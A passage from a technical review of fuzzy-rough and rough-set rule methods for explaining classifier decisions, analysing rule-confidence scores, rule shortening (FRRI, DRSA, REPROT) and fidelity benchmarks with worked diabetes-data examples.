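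On these six cases the forest's decisions follow glucose alone, since everyone above "low" is positive. The scores don't reflect this, because BMI counts as much as glucose in the distance. Cases d and e score higher than c and f only because their BMI differs from that of the two negative women. A feature that the classifier ignores can therefore raise a rule's confidence just by varying between patients.

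Case f has the same score as c, even though high glucose is further from low than medium glucose is, because the simple distance treats any two different symbols as equally far apart. The clustering step put the symbols in order, but Nápoles and colleagues explicitly drop that order when they write the rules. Using the number of steps between symbols as the distance would easily restore it. Case f would then be two steps from b, and its confidence would rise to 0.865, while c would stay at 0.632. Case e, two steps away in glucose and one in BMI, would reach 0.950. The scores would increase with distance from the forest's actual boundary, at least for glucose.

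### Four implicators with two results

Nápoles and colleagues compare four implicators, which they chose because the functions behave differently. All four return 1 when a ≤ b. When a is larger than b, they return the following values:

| Implicator | I(a, b) when a > b | Against an opposing rule, where b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b | 1 − a |
| Fodor | max(1 − a, b) | 1 − a |
| Gödel | b | 0 |
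| Goguen | b / a | 0 |

An opposing rule always has b = 0, which reduces the four functions to two. With hard labels, Łukasiewicz and Fodor give the same scores. Gödel and Goguen give 0 whenever a is above 0, which it always is, because the exponential never reaches 0, however many symbols differ. Under these two functions, a single opposing rule in the rule base therefore reduces the confidence to 0. If the classifier uses at least two classes, every rule has an opposing rule and so scores 0. In the six-patient example, Gödel and Goguen would make the whole last column zero.

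Nápoles and colleagues found the same pairing in their experiments: Goguen matched Gödel, and Fodor matched Łukasiewicz. They call the values from Gödel "shallow" and recommend Łukasiewicz or Fodor. If "shallow" means low but above zero, their program must differ somewhere from the printed equations. The recommendation is right in either case, since a score that is 0 for every rule is useless. Łukasiewicz is better because it can distinguish a rule with close opposition from one without, not because its average is higher.

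Functions beyond these four also collapse. Theerens, Lenz and Cornelis (2022), in *Choquet-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets*, note that the Łukasiewicz, Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach implicators all reduce to 1 minus the similarity when classes are all-or-nothing. The 2018 paper on cognitive networks lists ten functions, including those three. Four of the ten give 1 − a against an opposing case, and the other six give 0. In tests on 140 datasets, Nápoles and colleagues got their best accuracy with the Łukasiewicz t-norm in a later step of the classifier, whichever functions they used for the approximations. They then adopted the Łukasiewicz implicator as well, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring it to, say, Kleene-Dienes. Those two implicators give rules the same scores when labels are hard.

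### When the classifier is unsure

With probabilities instead of hard labels, the formula has an unexpected property. Suppose the forest gives case b, the woman with low glucose and medium BMI, a probability p of being negative. Her nearest opposing rule is still one symbol away, and her confidence is

min(p, 1 − 0.368p).

When the forest is certain (p = 1), the rule confidence is 0.632. It rises to 0.669 at p = 0.9 and 0.706 at p = 0.8, peaks at 0.731 when p = 0.731, and then falls as p falls further. A prediction the forest makes with probability 0.8 therefore gets a higher rule confidence than one it makes with certainty, even though the antecedents are identical.

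The score rises as the classifier becomes less sure because the similarity includes the factor A_j(x). This factor makes a less certain rule less similar to everything, including the rules that conflict with it, so those rules lower its score less. Few users would expect this of a score meant to show how far to trust a rule, though one could argue that a borderline member of a class supports a weaker claim, which is harder to contradict.

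Rules that predict the same class can also lower a rule's score when the scoring uses probabilities. For example, the forest can be certain about one woman's class but give another woman with the same symbols a probability of only 0.6 for that class. The Łukasiewicz implicator then returns 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6 for the pair, so the first woman's confidence can be at most 0.6, even with no opposing rule nearby.

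The opposing rule's probability, however, has no influence. A rule that concludes "positive" with probability 0.51 has a membership of 0 in "negative", just like one with probability 1, so a near tie counts as a complete contradiction. A small change would correct this by letting each rule belong to every class to the degree that the classifier reports. The near tie would then belong to "negative" to degree 0.49. If it had the same symbols as a negative rule with probability 1, it would limit that rule's confidence to 0.49 instead of 0.

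### The same words with opposite classes

With the simple distance and hard labels, a score of 0 means that two cases have the same words in their antecedents but the classifier put them in different classes, for a reason the vocabulary cannot express.

The refined distance removes this zero. Suppose two rules have the same eight symbols and opposite classes, and every symbol has a membership of 0.9. Each feature adds 0.5 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 to the distance, which comes to 0.4, and the confidence is 1 − exp(−0.4) = 0.33. If the words fit worse, the score goes up:

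| Membership of every symbol | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.330 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.699 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.865 |

The two rules in the last row have identical conditions but contradict each other, and their symbols describe both patients badly. Yet their confidence is as high as that of a rule whose nearest opposing rule differs in two symbols under the simple distance.

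Nápoles and colleagues chose this design because the same word can cover quite different numbers. If the word fits one of those numbers badly, sharing it is weaker evidence that the two patients are alike, so a contradiction between them is less serious. Discounting the conflict is therefore reasonable, but the formula turns the discount into confidence in the rule, even though a badly fitting word is also a reason to trust the rule less. A user who reads the memberships beside the symbols could notice the problem, but a user who filters by rule confidence would keep exactly the rules in the last row.

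The refined distance also doesn't track the numerical difference between two readings. In the earlier glucose example, readings of 0.41 and 0.59 are both "medium" with a membership of 0.53, and the refined distance between them on this feature is 0.23. Two women who both have a reading of 0.59 are also 0.23 apart, although their glucose is identical. If one of them had a reading of 0.61 instead, her word would become "high" and the distance would be 1.

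A distance based on the original values would avoid this. Theerens and colleagues, for example, divide the difference on each feature by the feature's standard deviation, subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity, with a minimum of 0, and average the similarities over the features. The 2018 cognitive networks also compared the numbers directly. A score based on such a distance would describe conflicts between patients, whereas the simple distance describes conflicts between rules as the user reads them. Either could be useful in an explanation. The refined distance falls between them, because it depends on how well the words fit rather than how far apart the patients are.

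### Checking the scores in print

The article reports enough scores to test which version of the formula produced them. Case 503, classified as negative with a probability of 1, has a confidence of 0.954. With the closed form and λ = 1, this corresponds to d* = 3.08. Three differing symbols would account for 3, and the five shared symbols for the remaining 0.08. This rule's printed memberships range from 0.956 to 0.988, so any five shared symbols must add at least 0.05 under the refined distance. A total of 3.08 is therefore plausible, whereas the simple distance would have given a confidence of 0.950.

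Case 504 does not fit the printed formula. The forest gave its class a probability of 0.85, so the outer minimum should keep the confidence at or below 0.85, but the printed value is 0.877. That value is possible with hard labels, where it corresponds to d* = 2.10. The two differing symbols contribute 2 and the six shared ones contribute 0.10, which is above their minimum of 0.07. The program most likely stored the forest's probability in the consequent but used hard labels to calculate the score.

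Two other facts suggest that the program used hard labels. First, Nápoles and colleagues report the same results for Łukasiewicz and Fodor. Hard labels guarantee this, whereas probabilities can produce different scores because the two treat an uncertain rule of the same class differently. Second, the 2018 paper, which uses nearly the same equations, assigned every case to its class with a membership of 1, so the later program may have inherited that step. Alternatively, the program may have kept the probability and left out the outer minimum. Case 504 would then need d* = 1.93. With one differing symbol, this requires the memberships of the other seven to average about 0.73 in the worse-fitting rule of each pair. That is far below any membership in the two printed rules, but it is still possible.

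If the program did use hard labels, users are probably better off. The class probability then measures how certain the classifier is, while the rule confidence measures the distance to the nearest instance that the classifier assigns to a different class. A prediction cannot get a higher rule confidence merely because the classifier is less certain of it.

Nápoles and colleagues also report a "complexity" of 0.138 for the diabetes problem, which they define as 1 minus the average confidence. The average confidence is therefore 0.862, close to the 0.865 that a rule gets when its nearest opponent differs from it in two symbols. Cases 503 and 504 differ in six symbols, so they hardly affect each other. Each must have a closer opponent elsewhere in the table, which the article does not print.

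### One odd decision

We can add a seventh woman, case g, to the six-patient example. She has high glucose and high BMI, like case e, but the forest classifies her as negative. With the simple distance, e's score drops from 0.865 to 0, and g also scores 0. The score of case d, which differs from g only in glucose, drops from 0.865 to 0.632. The mean over the table falls from 0.748 to 0.485. Adding nine more positive women with high glucose and high BMI would not raise e's score, and all nine would also score 0.

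A mistake in the data can produce such a case. If someone recorded the wrong diagnosis for g and the forest trained on it, the forest may well have memorised the error and repeated it. *GBFRS* (Xia, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a point well inside one class with a single mislabelled point beside it.

Several softer versions of the lower approximation reduce the influence of a single case. The *vaguely quantified* version replaces "all the cases that look like x belong to its class" with "most of them do". It divides the sum of x's similarities to the cases in its own class by the sum of its similarities to all cases, and converts this share into a degree of "most". Theerens and colleagues suggest a curve for "most" that is 0 up to a share of 0.3, rises smoothly, and reaches 1 at 0.9.

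The weighted average mentioned earlier is the *ordered weighted average*, which *Fuzzy granular approximation classifier* (2022) presents as a "softer" minimum. In a common scheme, the weights grow in equal steps from the largest value to the smallest, so three values get weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Theerens and colleagues apply the average only to the opposing cases, leaving out the values of 1 that agreeing cases contribute.

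The two versions treat the women with high glucose and high BMI differently:

| Version | Case e, positive | Case g, negative | Case e after adding nine more positives like her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordered weighted average of opposing cases | 0.432 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Vaguely quantified | 0.485 | 0.061 | 1.000 |

Only the vaguely quantified score shows g as the odd one out, because it is the only score in the table that counts agreeing cases. Counting them makes it close to a vote. Verbiest and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier built on this version always chooses the same class as an ordinary similarity-weighted vote, if both use the same similarity measure. A score of this kind is more like the share of similar patients with the same class than like a lower approximation.

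The ordered weighted average has another weakness in larger tables. Suppose a rule has 300 opposing rules, of which one has the same symbols and the others all differ in six. The plain minimum gives a confidence of 0. With weights that grow in equal steps, the contradicting rule has a weight of only 2/301 and the confidence is 0.991, which practically hides the one conflict that a user might want to know about. Steeper weights would make that conflict lower the confidence more, but someone would have to choose how steep.

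Evidence that softening helps comes from classification and feature selection. Theerens and colleagues tested nine ways of combining the values on 18 two-class datasets, assigning each new case to the class whose lower approximation it belonged to most. Versions based on the ordered weighted average had the best averages and medians. However, when the researchers used the training data to select a method for each dataset, the plain minimum was among the methods selected most often. Deleting the 10% of cases that looked most like outliers made the plain minimum worse on average, perhaps because some datasets had no real outliers.

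Xia and colleagues replace individual cases with clusters called *granular balls*. They split the data until a chosen share of each cluster has the same class, give the whole cluster its majority class, and calculate the lower approximation between clusters. A single mislabelled case in a cluster therefore takes the majority class before the calculation starts. They used the result to select features, trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on those features, and compared its accuracy with that of five other fuzzy-rough methods. When they changed 15% of the training labels at random, their method was the most accurate on nine of ten datasets. On a wine dataset it reached 0.757, against 0.720 for the best competitor. On a diabetes dataset with the same number of cases and features as the Pima data, it reached 0.614, against 0.608. With clean labels, a competitor did better on five of the ten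 datasets.

Methods score higher in these experiments if they ignore wrong labels, which may not be what an explainer should do. If the forest classifies g as negative, that is the forest's decision, whether or not her recorded diagnosis was wrong. A granular ball containing her and ten positive women would relabel her as positive, and the explanation would misreport that decision, which might be the one someone auditing the forest is looking for.

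One practical advantage of the plain minimum is that every score below 1 comes from a particular opposing rule, which the program could print beside the score. The module doesn't do this. A doctor who saw that case e scores 0 because of case g could check g's record and decide whether it contains an error, or whether the forest distinguishes the two women by something the words leave out.

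## Getting shorter rules from rough sets

Each of the 768 rules for the diabetes data has a condition on every feature, so it fits the woman it came from and few others. Rough-set methods can shorten such rules by dropping a condition whenever the remaining rule still covers no case of another class.

### Shortening a rule by hand

In the six-patient table, the forest classified women a and b, who have low glucose, as negative and the other four as positive. Case c gives the rule "if glucose is medium and BMI is medium, then positive". Dropping the glucose condition gives "if BMI is medium, then positive", which also covers b, a negative case, so the glucose condition must stay. Dropping only the BMI condition gives "if glucose is medium, then positive", which covers c and d, both positive. This raises coverage from one case in six to two and keeps precision at 1.

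Case d, with medium glucose and high BMI, can lose either condition. The table gives no reason to prefer one, because it contains no woman with low glucose and high BMI. If the forest goes by glucose alone, as it seems to on these six cases, it will classify such a woman as negative. Adding her as a seventh case separates the two short rules:

| Rule from case d, concluding "positive" | Coverage, six cases | Precision, six cases | Coverage, seven cases | Precision, seven cases |
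|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose medium and BMI high | 1/6 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Glucose medium | 2/6 | 1 | 2/7 | 1 |
| BMI high | 2/6 | 1 | 3/7 | 2/3 |

The full rule avoids the mistake only by covering almost nobody.

Rough-set theory calls the features that survive this kind of pruning a *reduct*. A reduct for a whole table is what feature selection looks for, a set that leaves the positive region unchanged and contains no unnecessary features. Glucose alone keeps all six women in the positive region. BMI alone keeps only a, d and e, because b, c and f all have medium BMI but do not all belong to the same class, so glucose is the table's only reduct. A single case can also have a reduct, which only has to separate that case from cases in other classes. Case d has two, and one of them leaves out the feature that the forest seems to use.

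This method works the same way wherever the labels come from. If the last column holds the forest's outputs instead of diagnoses, the short rules summarise the forest's decisions rather than the patients, and so help explain the forest.

### Fuzzy-Rough Rule Induction

*FRRI* (Fuzzy-Rough Rule Induction; Bollaert, Palangetić and colleagues, 2024) automated this procedure for numerical data. Like the Prolog module, it rescales each feature to between 0 and 1 and starts with one full-length rule per case, but it works with the numbers themselves, so a condition reads "glucose is similar to 0.65" instead of "glucose is high".

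FRRI then goes through the features of each rule in order. For each one it tries four options and keeps the first that leaves the rule covering no case of another class:

1. no condition on the feature;
2. "smaller than or similar to" the case's value;
3. "greater than or similar to" that value;
4. "similar to" that value.

The one-sided conditions are useful because they cover more cases. Among the six women, "glucose is medium or higher" covers all four positive cases, which would otherwise need two rules.

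Each rule also has a confidence, again based on the lower approximation of its class. FRRI calculates it from all the features and doesn't recalculate it after shortening the rule, so the confidence shown beside a shortened rule is that of the full rule, even though the shortened rule is broader. With the scoring used earlier for the six women, the full rule for case d differs from its nearest opposing rule in two symbols and has a confidence of 0.865. If only the glucose condition counted, the difference would be one symbol and the confidence would be 0.632.

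The second stage selects rules. Let z_uv be 1 if the shortened rule from case u covers case v, and 0 otherwise, and let r_u be 1 if the rule stays in the final set. FRRI looks for the solution that

minimises Σ_u r_u, subject to Σ_u r_u z_uv ≥ 1 for every case v.

The method keeps as few rules as possible while covering every case at least once. This is an integer programming problem, and solving it exactly can take a very long time on large datasets. There may be more than one smallest set of rules.

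Two rules are enough for the six women: "if glucose is low, then negative" and "if glucose is medium or higher, then positive". If the algorithm considers glucose first, it shortens case d to "if BMI is high, then positive", but the selection stage discards this rule because the others already cover d and e. Here, selection repairs a bad choice made during shortening, but it would not if only the BMI rule covered one of the positive women.

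FRRI classifies a new case by scoring each rule. The score is the smaller of the rule's confidence and the case's similarity to the rule on the worst-matching condition. The highest-scoring rule decides the class. Conflicting rules can therefore coexist, as they do in the Prolog module, but FRRI always gives a new case one answer.

The printed definitions don't fully explain how rules get shortened. Similarity is 1 minus the difference between two rescaled values, and a rule covers any case that matches it to a degree above 0. A glucose of 0.10 is similar to 0.65 to degree 0.45, so a condition at 0.65 would not exclude it. Under these definitions, a rule can exclude an opposing case only if the two lie at opposite ends of some feature's range. On real data, most rules would therefore fail the test even at full length and keep every condition. The rules that Bollaert and colleagues report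 are shorter, so their program probably uses a stricter similarity or a cut-off above 0.

### How short and how accurate

Bollaert and colleagues compared FRRI with four other rule learners on 18 datasets. Of these four, QuickRules is an earlier fuzzy-rough method, MODLEM uses classical rough sets, and FURIA and RIPPER use neither. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so each method classified each tenth of a dataset after learning from the other nine tenths. Balanced accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly within each class, averaged over the classes.

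| Method | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean number of rules | Mean conditions per rule | Balanced accuracy, Pima | Rules, Pima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRRI | 0.703 | 105 | 5.26 | 0.688 | 125 |
| MODLEM | 0.675 | 117 | 2.21 | 0.699 | 191 |
| QuickRules | 0.492 | 519 | 6.46 | 0.503 | 825 |
| FURIA | 0.684 | 18 | 3.49 | 0.703 | 13 |
| RIPPER | 0.662 | 10 | 2.57 | 0.699 | 4 |

FRRI had the highest mean accuracy, but FURIA had the best average rank across the datasets, 2.28 against 2.56 for FRRI. QuickRules was significantly less accurate than the rest, and no other difference in accuracy was significant. FRRI did best where one class was rare. It was the most accurate method on four of the six datasets whose largest class was more than six times the size of the smallest.

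FRRI's rule sets are still long for explanations. On the Pima data, FRRI used 125 rules with about five conditions each, some 635 conditions in total. That is far fewer than the 5,500 or so in a full-length rule base for the same training cases, but full-length rules are a very weak baseline for brevity. RIPPER reached a slightly higher balanced accuracy with four rules and about nine conditions in total, so someone who wants an overview of these data would do better with RIPPER.

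### The order of the features

Since FRRI tries to drop features one at a time, their order can affect the result, as it did for case d. In *Optimising the attribute order in Fuzzy Rough Rule Induction*, Bollaert, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) expected a better order to give fewer, shorter and more accurate rules. They tested three ways of ranking the features on the same 18 datasets. Two scored each feature by its statistical association with the class (correlation or mutual information). The third, QuickReduct, starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that enlarges the positive region most. In the six-patient table, it would pick glucose and stop.

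Reordering alone had no significant effect. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.703 with the original order and between 0.694 and 0.699 with the three new ones. Removing features as well gave a more mixed result:

| Features kept, ranked by QuickReduct | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean number of rules | Mean conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original order | 0.703 | 106 | 5.28 |
| All, reordered | 0.699 | 106 | 5.29 |
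| About 90% | 0.713 | 109 | 5.12 |
| About 80% | 0.693 | 115 | 4.95 |
| Only until the positive region is complete | 0.525 | 243 | 2.00 |

Bollaert and colleagues recommend removing up to a tenth of the features. The rules became significantly shorter, but only by about a sixth of a condition on average. The gain in accuracy was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.071). On the Pima data, removing one of the eight features lowered balanced accuracy from 0.681 to 0.660.

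QuickReduct stops when the selected features give a positive region as large as all the features do, so by the rough-set criterion nothing is missing. Yet the last row shows that accuracy fell sharply. The researchers suggest that different cases need different features, and that a feature that looks redundant over the whole table may be crucial for telling one case from its neighbours. This supports shortening each rule separately, as FRRI does.

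The finding about order may not hold for explanations, because the study measured accuracy, the number of rules and their length, but did not check whether the rules still used the same features. The two short rules for case d are equally long and equally precise on the six women, but one uses glucose and the other uses BMI. Reordering the columns could therefore change the stated reason for a decision without changing the classifier or any of the three measures.

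Both FRRI studies used true labels to learn and test the rules, so the accuracies above show how well the rules classify patients, wines or glass fragments, not how faithfully they reproduce a black-box classifier. Measuring fidelity would require running FRRI on a classifier's outputs and comparing the rules with the classifier on new cases. Fidelity could be higher or lower than these accuracies, because a classifier's boundary may be simpler than the true one or may have a shape that these rules fit badly.

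### Rules that follow an order

*A Comparative Study of Two Rule-Based Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Risk* (2022) applied rough-set rules to the outputs of a classifier called RETIPROGRAM, which estimates whether a diabetic patient is at risk of retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. RETIPROGRAM is a random forest of 100 fuzzy decision trees, in use at a hospital in Reus, Spain. It uses nine features, including age, years since diagnosis, type of treatment and HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term glucose control, and its accuracy is 80%. The researchers explained its decisions on 1,111 test patients.

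Both methods in the comparison begin with about 800 artificial patients who resemble the real one. A search changes one feature at a time by a small step, checks how the forest classifies the result, and stops following a path once the class changes. It also searches around the nearest known patient in the other class. Sex stays fixed and age can only increase, so the explanation cannot include advice to become younger. The forest labels all the artificial patients, and a simple model learns from those labels. This model is a decision tree in C-LORE-F and a set of rules from the dominance-based rough set approach (DRSA) in the alternative.

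DRSA assumes that the features and classes are ordered and that they rise or fall together, for instance that a higher HbA1c never means a lower risk. Its rules therefore use "at least" and "at most". A patient belongs to the lower approximation of "at risk" if every patient whose values are at least as high on all features is also at risk. The algorithm then looks for a set of rules that covers the lower approximations and has no superfluous rules or conditions.

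C-LORE-F did better on every fidelity measure in the main comparison. *Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) used the same forest and test patients, and reported that C-LORE-F matched the forest's class for every explained patient and for 99% of the artificial ones. The 99% figure overstates the method's fidelity, because the decision tree had learned from those same artificial patients. DRSA's fidelity was about ten percentage points lower over all the artificial patients than over those covered by the rule for the explained patient's own class, so most of its mistakes concerned the opposite class.

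A better test used real patients from the test set at increasing distances from the one being explained. Fidelity fell with distance for both methods, but faster for DRSA. The study concludes that DRSA should be chosen when locality matters most. This doesn't follow, because a faster decline helps only if DRSA is also more faithful near the patient, and on the artificial neighbours it was less faithful.

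The two methods differed less on counterfactuals. When either method offered a single altered record, the forest nearly always gave it the other class. DRSA could offer more alternatives, and they were closer to the original patient, but a smaller share of them changed the class as their number grew. Both methods changed about one feature in nine. Some of the changes make poor advice. One patient's options were to lower her HbA1c or to change her type of treatment, but the forest probably uses the treatment only as a sign of how advanced the diabetes is. Either method took about nine seconds per explanation, almost all of it spent generating the artificial patients.

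The six-patient table illustrates one possible reason for DRSA's weaker fidelity. Without case g, DRSA gives the same two glucose rules as above. Case g is the added woman with high glucose and high BMI whom the forest classified as negative. Her values on both features are at least as high as those of all four positive women, so none of the four meets the condition for the lower approximation. The lower approximation is then empty, and DRSA produces no rule for "positive". In the ordinary fuzzy-rough scoring, g reduced only case e to 0. A random forest's predictions need not follow any order, and the retinopathy study used the strict version of DRSA, which allows no exceptions. The study did not test whether such exceptions caused the loss of fidelity, but a version that allows a few would be easy to try.

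### Reducts of an image

Bello, Nápoles and colleagues (2024), in *REPROT*, extended reducts to image classifiers. A photograph has no columns such as glucose or BMI, so their method divides it into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, and can hide any of them. A reduct is the smallest set of visible superpixels with which the model still detects the object. The explanation is the photograph with all the other superpixels hidden.

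To find a reduct, REPROT first generates random versions of the photograph with most patches hidden and keeps those in which the model still detects the object. It then takes the one least like the original and looks for the smallest sufficient set of patches within it. The size of that set is the upper limit for the main search, which tries each patch of the photograph alone, then every pair, every triple and so on, stopping at the first size that works. If several sets of that size work, REPROT shows the one that gives the model the highest confidence.

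The preparation seems unnecessary. The main search starts from the smallest sets and stops as soon as it succeeds, so it would find the same reducts without an upper limit. The preparation also takes a lot of computation. The number of random versions is a tenth of the number of possible patch combinations, so with 20 patches the model has to process 104,857 versions. Finding a reduct of three patches directly would take at most 1,350 runs.

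Bello and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, which classifies whole images, and on two object detectors, Yolov5 and Mask R-CNN. Inception-v3 could recognise a toucan, a daisy and a red fox from a single patch each, but needed seven for a tabby cat. One photograph of an African elephant had several reducts of equal size. The trunk and front legs mattered most, but the model also needed a patch of jungle. Reducts can therefore show when a classifier relies on the background, like the snow behind the wolves in the example from Guidotti and colleagues.

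For the two detectors, the researchers compared REPROT with LIME on 20 objects. For each object, they used as many of LIME's highest-ranked patches as the reduct contained. Each detector found all 20 objects from the reducts but missed 11 from LIME's patches. The reducts were certain to succeed, because a set of patches counts as a reduct only if the model detects the object from it. The comparison does show that LIME's top patches are often insufficient on their own, but LIME was built to estimate how much each patch contributes, not to find the smallest sufficient set.

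In the same table, Yolov5 and Mask R-CNN needed equal numbers of patches for 11 of the 20 objects, a comparison the researchers did not emphasise. For the others, the difference was sometimes large. A horse took two patches with Yolov5 and five with Mask R-CNN, and a bus took three and ten. Both models found these objects in the full photographs, so models can give the same answer but need different evidence for it.

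REPROT also differs from FRRI in how it tests whether something can be removed. FRRI drops a condition if no recorded case contradicts the shorter rule, so it can wrongly drop one when an unusual combination is missing from the data. REPROT hides a patch and runs the model on the altered photograph, so the missing combination can't cause the same error. However, the model must then classify photographs with most of their area hidden, which look unlike anything it was trained on.

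A similar check would settle the choice for case d. If we keep her BMI high but change her glucose from medium to low, and the forest then predicts "negative", the glucose condition has to stay. If we keep her glucose at medium and the forest predicts "positive" with her BMI at both medium and low, the BMI condition can probably go, though testing a few values from each range would be safer than testing one. Someone who has only a file of the forest's past decisions can't do this check, because it requires running the forest on new inputs.

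## Whether the rules predict what the classifier does

A rule base can be almost free of contradictions and still predict the classifier's decisions poorly. Rule confidence measures only how far the rules for the recorded cases conflict. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the classifier agree. It needs to be tested on new cases, because on the recorded ones each of the module's rules repeats the classifier's decision.

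### Confident rules that predict badly

To predict the classifier's output for a new patient, we must decide which rule applies to her. The module's queries find only rules that match exactly, but its chatbot can also find the rule closest to the one it last used. We could extend this by giving a new patient the class of the rule that differs from her in the fewest symbols.

Suppose a forest classifies a woman as positive whenever her glucose is high, regardless of her BMI, blood pressure and age. Each feature has two symbols, low and high. The records contain twenty women, ten with low values on all four features and ten with high values on all four. Every rule then differs from its nearest opposing rule in four symbols. With hard labels, the simple distance and λ = 1, every rule has a confidence of 0.982.

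Ten new women arrive, all with high glucose:

| New patients | Glucose | BMI, blood pressure, age | Forest's class | Class of the nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | high | all low | positive | negative |
| 4 | high | all high | positive | positive |

The fidelity is 0.4, although the rules have almost the highest confidence that four features allow. Always answering "positive" would have given a fidelity of 1. If we require exact matches, the rules cover only the last four women, so coverage is 0.4 and precision is 1.

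If the records also included a woman for each of the fourteen missing combinations of symbols, every rule would have an opposing rule that differs from it only in glucose, and every confidence would drop to 0.632. But every new patient would have an exact match, and fidelity would rise to 1, provided that the forest's threshold lies where "low" glucose becomes "high". Because the added women lie close to the forest's decision boundary, they lower the rules' confidence but also show where the boundary is.

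Halving λ in the original table lowers every confidence to 0.865 but changes no predictions, because each new patient's nearest rule stays the same.

### What the module's tests measured

Nápoles and colleagues tested their module on ten datasets, each with 57 to 990 cases and up to eleven classes. They varied λ, the implicator and the number of symbols per feature (from 2 to 20), and plotted the average rule confidence. On most datasets, this confidence levelled off at five to ten symbols.

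Average confidence is a poor target for tuning because it can rise as the rules become less useful. With 20 symbols per feature, two patients rarely share a symbol, so their rules rarely conflict, but a new patient will hardly ever match a rule exactly. Nápoles and colleagues chose five symbols partly because more would make the rules harder to read. A fidelity test could have shown whether rules with five symbols also predict the classifier well. In Tekin's experiments with random forests, average fidelity rose from 0.870 with two symbols to 0.893 with three and 0.910 with five, so more symbols can help, at least with rules that generalise beyond one case.

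The article's conclusion calls rule confidence "a tool to assess the correctness of explanations", which claims too much. Confidence also affects which rules a user sees first, since the chatbot's "top rules" are those with the highest confidence. These rules tend to describe unusual patients, because few other patients are similar enough to conflict with them. All three top rules in the diabetes example describe women with medium or high insulin, although almost half of the women have a recorded insulin value of zero. An expert would learn little from these rules about how the forest classifies typical patients.

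Nápoles and colleagues do not report fidelity on held-out cases, precision or coverage, and they did not run a user study. They compare the module with ten other methods, including LIME, SHAP and CHIRPS, in a table of eleven properties such as "fast", "deterministic", "model-agnostic" and "provides counterfactual explanations". The table does not include fidelity. By their account, the module has every property listed except freedom from user-set parameters.

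Nápoles and colleagues compare the methods qualitatively because, they say, intuitiveness and the ability to give counterfactuals from the domain "are not easily measurable quantitatively". This is fair for intuitiveness, which would need an experiment with people, such as showing doctors the rules and asking them to predict the forest's answer for new patients. But the reason does not apply to the rest of the table. Speed can be given in seconds. For counterfactuals, one can count how many are real cases and how many change the classifier's decision, and the retinopathy study made the second count. Fidelity can be measured too, and Nápoles and colleagues themselves describe CHIRPS as returning each rule with estimates of its precision and coverage. The label "deterministic" holds only if the program fixes the starting guess for fuzzy c-means, which can otherwise settle on different centres.

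The diabetes example already had the data to test fidelity. The module could have built its rules from the 614 training cases, predicted the forest's class for the 154 test cases, and counted the agreements. Two baselines would help interpret the result. The forest classified 103 of the test cases as negative, so always answering "negative" has a fidelity of 0.669. Giving each woman's true diagnosis, without knowing anything about the forest, has a fidelity of 0.766. A rule base that scored 0.75 would therefore have shown little about the forest in particular.

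### How closely rules can follow a classifier

Tekin's 2026 benchmark comes closest to the missing test, because it measures how closely fuzzy rules stated in words match the model's predictions on held-out data. It covers random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and 13 datasets, twelve for classification and one for predicting a number. Tekin built the rules on two thirds of each dataset and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until every third had served as the test set.

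Tekin's method selects between four and seven features and lists every combination of three symbols on them. Each combination becomes a rule for the class that the classifier gives most often to the training cases in it, with each case weighted by its membership. The method then drops the unreliable rules and shortens the others. All the rules that match a new case to some degree vote on its class. Tekin's rules also have a "confidence", which is the weighted share of a rule's cases that the classifier assigns to the rule's class. Unlike the module's score, this is a graded form of precision.

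He compared the rules with two others that also predict a class. One was a *tree surrogate*, a decision tree trained on the classifier's outputs. The other was Anchors, which looks for a rule around a single case that holds with high precision. The averages over all datasets and families were:

| Method | Fidelity | Coverage | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tekin's fuzzy rules | 0.878 | 0.9996 | 175.8 | 3.61 |
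| Tree surrogate | 0.890 | 1 | 17.3 | 3.96 |
| Anchors | 0.963 | 0.228 | 5.0 | 2.87 |

The figure for Anchors includes only the cases its rules cover, which are less than a quarter of the total, and only the seven datasets on which it produced valid rules. On the twelve classification datasets, the fuzzy rules had an average fidelity of 0.889 and the tree 0.900, a difference that was not significant. A separate test supported the conclusion that the two are within five percentage points of each other. The fuzzy rules, which use words instead of numerical thresholds, were therefore almost as faithful as the tree, but there were ten times as many of them.

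Tekin also reports that the fuzzy rules overtook the tree, by 0.904 to 0.893 on five datasets, when both had the same tuning budget. But elsewhere in the article he describes that tree as untuned, so this is weak evidence that the fuzzy rules are better. He also re-implemented four other fuzzy methods from their published descriptions. They scored from 0.668 to 0.886 on the classification datasets, while his own method scored 0.902 in the same test. This spread suggests that fidelity has to be measured separately for each fuzzy method.

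The rule sets can be much smaller. A selection that covered 95% of cases needed a median of only four rules per dataset and still had a fidelity of 0.873. But on at least one dataset it consisted of a single rule, which gives nearly every case the same class. When a classifier assigns most cases to one class, always predicting that class also gives high fidelity, so these figures would be more informative if compared with that baseline.

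The fuzzy rules did much worse on California Housing, a dataset outside the 13 where the task is to predict house prices. Fidelity here means R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the explanation reproduces. The fuzzy rules reached 0.422 and the tree surrogate 0.840. Tekin blames the coarse grid of symbols and each rule's fixed output value. Fixed values can't be the whole reason, because each leaf of an ordinary regression tree also outputs one. But every leaf can have a different value, whereas Tekin's rules choose from at most as many values as there are symbols per feature. This result is weak evidence about classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. The more relevant weakness for them is the artificial same-sign problem described earlier, where the tree surrogate averaged 0.839 and the fuzzy rules 0.736, though the tree fell to 0.540 on one test split.

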